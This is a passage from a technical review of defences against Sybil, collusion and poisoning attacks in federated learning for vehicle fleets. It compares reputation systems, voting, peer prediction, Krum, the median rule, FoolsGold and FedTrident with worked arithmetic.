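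PathRank has both protections. It ranks peers by the length of the shortest path from the observer, where stronger trust makes a step shorter. A peer can affect the ranks only of peers whose shortest path runs through it, and those peers already rank below it. But because PathRank uses only the shortest path to each peer, one mistaken endorsement from a peer close to the observer is enough to give a cheat a high rank. None of these methods stops a spy, because a spy has earned the trust placed in it and the observer has no reason to doubt it.

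They also have drawbacks for a fleet. If the first cars in northern Norway have exchanged updates with only one car known to the others, the capacity of that one connection limits all their scores, however good their photographs of ice are. Scores also differ from one observer to the next. If each car combined its neighbours' updates according to its own scores, the cars would end up with different models. A fleet that wants one shared model therefore has to agree on whose scores to use.

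### Voting on the shared model

OpenCLAW-Nexus lets clients vote instead of choosing a trusted position. After combining the updates, the clients decide whether to accept the new shared model. Each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's rating, and clients rated 0.3 or below can't vote. Accepting the model requires 67% of the total weight, and changing its architecture requires 80%.

The two-thirds requirement also keeps the network from accepting two different models at once. If both received 67%, voters with at least 34% of the weight would have approved both. Honest clients approve only one, so this can't happen as long as malicious clients hold less than 33%.

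Jia and colleagues tested the vote on 1,000 honest machines and up to 300 Sybils. They counted a decision as correct if it matched the result of testing the new model on the public images. With 300 Sybils, 84.2% of decisions were correct, compared with 62.8% when each new identity instead had to solve a puzzle before voting and 47.6% when votes depended on a fixed initial stake. The puzzle took five seconds of computing, so the attacker needed 25 minutes for 300 identities. Jia and colleagues report most results from single runs, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

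Proven honest clients have ratings of about 0.85 and newcomers have 0.5, so 300 Sybils make up 23% of the voters but only 15% of the weight. They can't decide a vote alone, but they can change how much honest support a model needs. A good model needs 79% of the honest weight instead of 67% if all the Sybils vote against it, while a bad model they all support still passes only if honest clients with 61% of the honest weight vote for it by mistake. The Sybils are therefore likely to block good models more often than they push through bad ones.

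A larger Sybil attack would block every decision. The 1,000 honest clients have a total weight of 850, which falls below 67% of the combined weight once there are about 840 Sybils with a rating of 0.5 each.

| Rating of each Sybil | Sybils needed to block every model | Sybils needed to approve any model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 840 | About 3,450 |
| 0.85 | About 490 | About 2,030 |

The 100-cycle wait for new identities delays the attack but doesn't make it smaller. If a cycle is one training round, the wait is short, since a round took about 32 seconds when the machines were spread across several cloud providers. The limit on uncertainty may also force the attacker to send a dozen good updates from each identity first. That takes more work, but it also raises each identity's rating towards 0.85. At that rating, the attacker needs only about 490 identities, the same number as if every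 client had an equal vote.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a client could behave well to build up a rating and then attack. Ageing the ratings doesn't help against identities that have only just earned them. Making identities scarce would again protect better. If each enrolled car could run only one client, an attacker would need hundreds of cars to block a fleet of 1,000 honest ones.

### Catching colluders or paying for honesty

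OpenCLAW-Nexus also looks for collusion directly, using a statistical test of whether clients' votes are related. It lowers the ratings of clients whose votes are too closely related, with a threshold that unrelated voters would cross 1% of the time. Jia and colleagues describe no experiment with this test, and it could penalize many honest clients. A thousand clients form almost 500,000 pairs, so if the system tested every pair once, about 5,000 would fail by chance even if no clients colluded.

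Honest evaluators also agree with one another, because they are judging the same updates. Suppose half of all updates are good and each evaluator is right 85% of the time. A plain test of whether two evaluators vote independently would typically flag an honest pair after about 30 shared updates. The test would have to look for agreement beyond what the quality of the updates explains, but the system knows that quality only through the votes. Colluders could also vote honestly on everyone else's updates and lie only about their own, which would make them look much like good evaluators.

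Another option is to reward honest votes, but rewarding evaluators whenever they agree doesn't do this. In an example from Loiseau, adapted here to updates, half of all updates are good, and a rather weak test passes 85% of good updates and 45% of bad ones. If one evaluator's test fails an update, there is still a 54% chance that the other evaluator's test passed it. Voting to pass is therefore more likely to earn the reward, whatever the evaluator's own test showed.

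Peer prediction removes this temptation by treating each vote as a forecast of the other evaluator's vote. A vote to pass counts as a forecast that the other evaluator will pass the update with a probability of 71%, and a vote to fail counts as a forecast of 54%. These are the true probabilities after a passed test and a failed test, respectively. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the other evaluator's actual vote. If the other evaluator is honest, an honest vote earns more on average than a false one. After a failed test, for example, the averages are −0.69 and −0.76.

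Two colluders can agree to pass everything. Each then earns −0.34 per update, while two honest evaluators average −0.63. Loiseau considers it less likely that raters would settle on always giving the same answer, which is plausible for strangers who can't communicate. But as Prost notes, these methods assume that raters don't collude, and evaluators who belong to the same attacker don't need to reach an agreement.

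## When clients coordinate their updates

A central server that judges every update itself takes no reports from clients, so colluders can't praise one another or accuse a rival. They can still influence the ratings, because the server usually judges an update by comparing it with others from the same round. If six of 20 vehicles coordinate, they supply 30% of the updates that define what is normal. In EigenTrust, colluders could multiply only the trust that honest peers had given them. Here they need no prior trust, because a new vehicle's update enters the comparison on the same terms as an established one's. Colluders who can easily create identities can also add more updates.

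Krum and similar defences favour updates that resemble most other clients' updates, whereas FoolsGold and FedTrident treat unusually similar updates as suspicious.

*ACE* (2024), a paper on attacks that distort measures of clients' contributions, describes Sniper, another defence that treats similar updates as a sign of honesty. Sniper links any two updates that lie within a set distance and accepts the largest group in which every update is linked to every other. Suppose six attackers send nearly identical updates, while the 14 honest updates are so spread out that no such group among them has more than five members. Sniper accepts the six attackers and rejects every honest vehicle, whereas FoolsGold penalises the attackers. If the honest vehicles instead send similar updates because they all drive in one city, and the attackers' updates vary, Sniper accepts only the honest vehicles, but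 FoolsGold penalises them.

### Trusting the crowd

Krum gives each update i a score:

score(i) = the sum of the distances from i to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours

Here n is the number of updates and f is the number assumed to be malicious. With 20 updates and f = 6, each score covers 12 neighbours. Krum keeps only the update with the lowest score, while its variant Multi-Krum averages the m lowest-scoring updates. The median rule sets each parameter of the new model to the middle value among those the clients sent.

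Suppose five honest vehicles send the values 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 for one parameter, so their mean and median are both 4. Two colluders want a lower value. With n = 7 and f = 2, Krum scores each value by its distance to its three nearest neighbours.

| Value both colluders send | Plain average | Median | Krum's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −25.7 | 2 | 2, 4 or 6 (tied) |
| 1 | 3.1 | 2 | 1 |

Both rules withstand the crude attack. When the colluders stay near the honest values, the median moves to 2. Krum selects a colluder's value, because each colluder has an identical neighbour at distance zero. The plain average moves much less. A rule that rewards agreement can therefore do more harm than no defence if the attackers agree with one another and stay within the honest range.

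Label-flipping attackers send updates that resemble honest ones even without trying to disguise them. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) had one client train twice on the same pictures, first with true labels and then with one class relabelled. The two complete updates were only 0.41 degrees apart, but the angle was 115 degrees for the two output neurons that the false labels affected. Krum compares complete updates, in which millions of other parameters obscure this difference.

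Attackers can also deliberately imitate honest clients. In the ALIE attack, colluders pool their own honest updates to estimate how much honest updates vary, then all shift in the same harmful direction by an amount that looks ordinary. Younesi's *FLARE* detected this attack poorly on images of house numbers and everyday objects. The model's loss, a measure of error, rose from 0.46 without an attack to 2.16 on house numbers, and from 1.49 to 3.85 on everyday objects. The loss on everyday objects was higher than the 2.30 that a model would get by giving all ten answers equal probability.

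Younesi and colleagues also designed a subtler attack, in which each malicious client mixes its honest update with an imitation of other clients' updates and a small, persistent drift. It did less damage, with losses of 1.60 and 1.29. No single update looks unusual, so detecting the attack requires noticing the drift over many rounds.

### Ratings based only on agreement

*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, which Bouchiha and Blanc published in August 2026, turns agreement into a rating without any test data. In their words, "trust is not measured by performance, but by agreement with robust consensus". The server first averages each update with its nearest neighbours, then applies Multi-Krum to the results. It updates each client's rating as follows:

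- C = α × closeness + (1 − α) × accepted
- new rating = β × old rating + (1 − β) × C

"Accepted" is 1 if Multi-Krum keeps the client's update and 0 otherwise. "Closeness" lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for updates closer to the other updates. The number α sets the balance between the two, and β determines how slowly the rating changes.

In the main experiments, six of 20 clients were malicious and Multi-Krum kept 13 updates per round, so it rejected seven regardless of how many clients attacked. If all six attackers are among the seven, an honest client has a 7% chance of being rejected, compared with 35% if nobody attacks. Honest clients' ratings would therefore fall when the attacks stopped.

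The published results for ordinary Multi-Krum fit this arithmetic. It rejected 7% of honest updates when the attack began at once, 18% when it began in round 30 of 100, and 26% when it began in round 60. The fixed number of rejections alone would produce about 16% and 24% in the two later cases. Bouchiha and Blanc attribute the increase to attackers having more time to blend in, but that probably explains little of it.

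The paper's own filter did better, with a reported rejection rate of 19% when there were no attackers. That figure is hard to reconcile with keeping 13 of 20 updates, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Even at 19%, some honest clients lose reputation only because the filter must reject somebody.

The ratings separated the two groups well, at about 0.81 for honest clients and 0.08 for malicious ones. However, they come from a simulation that drew each acceptance or rejection at random from the filter's measured error rates. Every honest client had the same chance of rejection, so the simulation didn't test whether the filter would keep rejecting a car with unusual data. Malicious clients can also keep high ratings when the filter misses them. With DeepSight, a filter that caught no attackers in these tests, they finished at 0.76.

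### Distrusting similarity

FoolsGold, which *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced, compares clients' records instead of single updates. Let Hᵢ be the sum of client i's past updates. The server finds each client's closest match and gives the client less weight the closer that match is:

- vᵢ = the highest cosine similarity between Hᵢ and any other client's H
- weight of client i = 1 − vᵢ, before rescaling

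Two attackers with a similarity of 0.98 each get a weight of 0.02, while an honest car whose closest match has a similarity of 0.3 gets 0.7. But two honest cars that drive the same commuter route might have a similarity of 0.9 and get only 0.1 each. A correction called pardoning reduces the penalty for honest clients that resemble an attacker, but not for two honest cars that are each other's closest match.

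FoolsGold misses attackers whose updates differ enough from one another. Suppose two attackers each add an unrelated change, as large as the poison itself, to the poison they share. The cosine similarity of their updates drops from 1 to 0.5. If the changes are random in every round, a long record exposes the attackers, because the shared poison adds up while the random changes partly cancel. After 12 rounds, the similarity of their records rises to 0.92. But if the differences persist, for instance because the attackers' cars drive on different roads, the similarity stays at 0.5 however long the record is.

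A lone attacker's update has no near-duplicate, so *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* recommends combining FoolsGold with a defence against small numbers of attackers. A server that rejected both outliers and near-duplicates would force attackers to send updates that resemble those of honest vehicles with their own data. The harm they could still do would depend on how much the data varied between honest vehicles.

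*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) confirmed that FoolsGold resists Sybil attacks much better than plain averaging, but found that FoolsGold's computing time grows with the square of the number of clients because it compares every pair. A fleet of 100 cars has 4,950 pairs, and a fleet of 1,000 has 499,500.

### Opposite assumptions, similar results

In their 2026 experiment, Liu and Papadimitratos tested both kinds of rule against attackers that change their target. The table gives percentages for EfficientNet-B1, averaged over the road condition, surface material and unevenness tasks.

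| Defence | Treats similarity as | Source recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.4 | 32.7 |
| Krum | Honest | 30.3 | 47.3 |
| Median | Honest | 54.1 | 23.9 |
| FoolsGold | Suspicious | 54.7 | 20.5 |
| FedTrident | Suspicious | 81.6 | 3.0 |

The median and FoolsGold start from opposite assumptions but performed almost equally well. Krum again did worse than no defence on average, although it helped on surface material. FedTrident's large lead can't come from its assumption alone, since it also excludes vehicles and subtracts their past updates. FedTrident was also tested only against attackers that shared a target in every round.

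### When the denser cluster is honest

FedTrident splits the updates of each round into two clusters and discards the denser one. The idea comes from *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, which observed that attackers' updates usually form a tighter cluster than honest ones. But that paper's rule also takes the size of each cluster into account:

score = (cluster's share of all updates) × (average, over its members, of the largest angle to another member)

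The server discards the cluster with the lower score, so a tight or small cluster is more likely to be discarded. Liu and Papadimitratos keep only the density criterion. The examples below compare the two versions using invented angles.

| Situation | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Discarded by density alone | Discarded by density and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers alike | 14 honest, 80° | 6 malicious, 30° | Malicious | Malicious |
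| Attackers vary | 14 honest, 80° | 6 malicious, 100° | Honest | Malicious |
| Attackers vary and form a majority | 9 honest, 80° | 11 malicious, 100° | Honest | Honest |
| No attackers | 12 honest, mixed roads, 80° | 8 honest, one city, 40° | The city cars | The city cars |

In the second case, FedTrident would discard all 14 honest updates and build the next model only from poisoned ones. Taking size into account prevents this here, but can still fail when attackers are a minority. With 20 cars and the same angles, the rule would discard the attackers if there were eight of them, but if there were nine, it would discard the 11 honest cars.

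Neither version handles the last case, which becomes common once FedTrident has excluded the attackers. If the denser cluster contained eight of 20 honest cars, chosen at random, each car would be flagged 40% of the time. FedTrident's ratings begin to drift towards exclusion at about half that rate, so to prevent this, the denser cluster could contain no more than about four cars on average.

The server wouldn't be flagging cars at random, either, because cars with similar data would tend to end up in the denser cluster together. If it flagged the same city cars every time, even a car with a perfect rating would be removed after four appearances. With 20 of the 70 remaining cars chosen per round, that would take about 14 rounds. The server would then subtract those cars' past updates from the model and split the remaining cars in the same way.

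Liu and Papadimitratos ran FedTrident with no attackers at the start of a test that raised the malicious share from zero to 40%. But for that run, they report only the attack success rate, which was low on water with DeiT-Tiny. The model therefore seldom mistook water for dry road, but that could have been true even if the server had excluded many honest cars, as long as the remaining cars had enough photographs of both. A count of the honest cars excluded would show whether this happened.

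The 2022 paper limits its two-cluster rule to data spread evenly or slightly unevenly across clients. In an extreme case where each client had pictures of only one class, the updates formed many clusters, and the attackers' cluster lay close to that of honest clients with the target class. For such data, the paper uses HDBSCAN, as vehicular FLARE does. HDBSCAN doesn't force the updates into two clusters, but it marks any update outside a cluster as bad, so the only car in a round that has driven on snow could be excluded.

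### When attackers win a round

Krum and the median assume that most updates are honest. A fleet with an honest majority can still produce a round with a malicious one, because the server picks only some of the vehicles. If M of 100 vehicles are malicious and the server picks 20, the chance of picking exactly k malicious vehicles is

C(M, k) × C(100 − M, 20 − k) / C(100, 20)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up the results for k from 11 to 20 gives the chance of a captured round, meaning one in which most of the chosen vehicles are malicious.

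| Malicious vehicles | Chance that a round is captured | Expected captured rounds in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| 45 of 100 | 23% | 13.5 |

If the server never excludes anyone, 30 attackers have about a 40% chance of capturing at least one round in 60. With 45, they would capture nearly a quarter of rounds, even though the fleet still meets FedTrident's assumption that fewer than half its vehicles are malicious. Choosing 40 vehicles per round instead of 20 would reduce the chance of capture in any one round to about 0.01% with 30 attackers, but only to about 15% with 45.

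A round controlled by attackers damages the model once, but it can distort the ratings for much longer. Suppose 11 of 20 clients send identical poisoned updates to a server that uses Multi-Krum to keep the 13 updates with the lowest scores. The poisoned updates score lowest, so the server accepts all 11 and two honest updates, and rejects the other seven honest clients.

In Bouchiha and Blanc's scheme, the effect on ratings depends on β. At its initial value of 0.95, and ignoring closeness, a rejected honest client drops from 0.80 to 0.76 and an accepted attacker rises from 0.08 to 0.13. But β falls during training, reaching 0.475 by round 25 with the recommended settings. From the same starting ratings, the honest client would then drop to 0.38 and the attacker would rise to 0.56, so one captured round would put the attacker above the honest client. These ratings also affect the next round,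 because the server gives highly rated clients more weight when it averages neighbouring updates.

Rules that penalize similarity cope better with a captured round. FoolsGold penalizes eleven nearly identical updates as heavily as six, and FedTrident would still discard them if they formed the denser cluster. When FedTrident discards the wrong cluster, each honest car in that cluster loses at least 0.15 of its rating, while each attacker gains 0.05 and its growing penalty resets.

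Wrongful exclusions also make later captures more likely. If the server excluded ten honest cars from a fleet with 45 attackers, half of the remaining 90 would be malicious, and the chance of a captured round would rise from 23% to 40%. Excluding attackers has the opposite effect, so the early rounds matter most, when the ratings still contain little information about any car.

### Long records and independent test data

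Defenders can argue that coordination is hard to hide for long. Jia and colleagues tested this in OpenCLAW-Nexus, which rates clients using accuracy tests on 5,000 public images. When 20% of clients used the ALIE attack, the model correctly classified 67.3% of images of everyday objects, compared with 58.4% with Krum. The attack still lowered OpenCLAW-Nexus's accuracy by ten percentage points, from 77.3% without attackers.

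However, the record has to be long enough. In another of their experiments, the ratings of honest and unreliable clients took about 50 rounds to separate, and until then the system did no better than plain averaging. It selected half of its 200 training clients each round, so each client took part about 25 times in those 50 rounds. A car in the simulated fleet takes part only 12 times in its whole training run.

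Test data that attackers don't control help more directly, because they give the server a standard that coordinated updates can't change, however many there are. But the test has to measure the harm the attackers intend. Bouchiha and Blanc also tested AutoDFL, which scores updates by how much they improve overall accuracy and reduce the model's error on test data. Against backdoor attacks on a model for traffic signs, it caught only 18% to 53% of malicious clients, because a backdoor leaves performance on ordinary pictures almost unchanged. AutoDFL also took 17 seconds to process 20 clients' updates, compared with 0.3 seconds for Bouchiha and Blanc's filter.

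Public test images are also vulnerable because, as Jia and colleagues warn, clients could tune their updates to a benchmark they see repeatedly. A secret set would be safer, and 500 photographs of water would be enough to reveal a serious attack. With a source recall of 75%, the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

Such a set could also replace FedTrident's assumption about density. The server could average the updates in each of the two clusters and test both models on the photographs. If only one model confused water with dry road, the server would discard that cluster, and if both did well, it would keep all the updates and penalise nobody. This requires two tests per round instead of 20, and would take about two seconds with ResNet-18. An honest cluster with no photographs of water might still fail, so the server would need to treat a single failure as weak evidence.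 FedTrident's optional check on the averaged model already requires such photographs.
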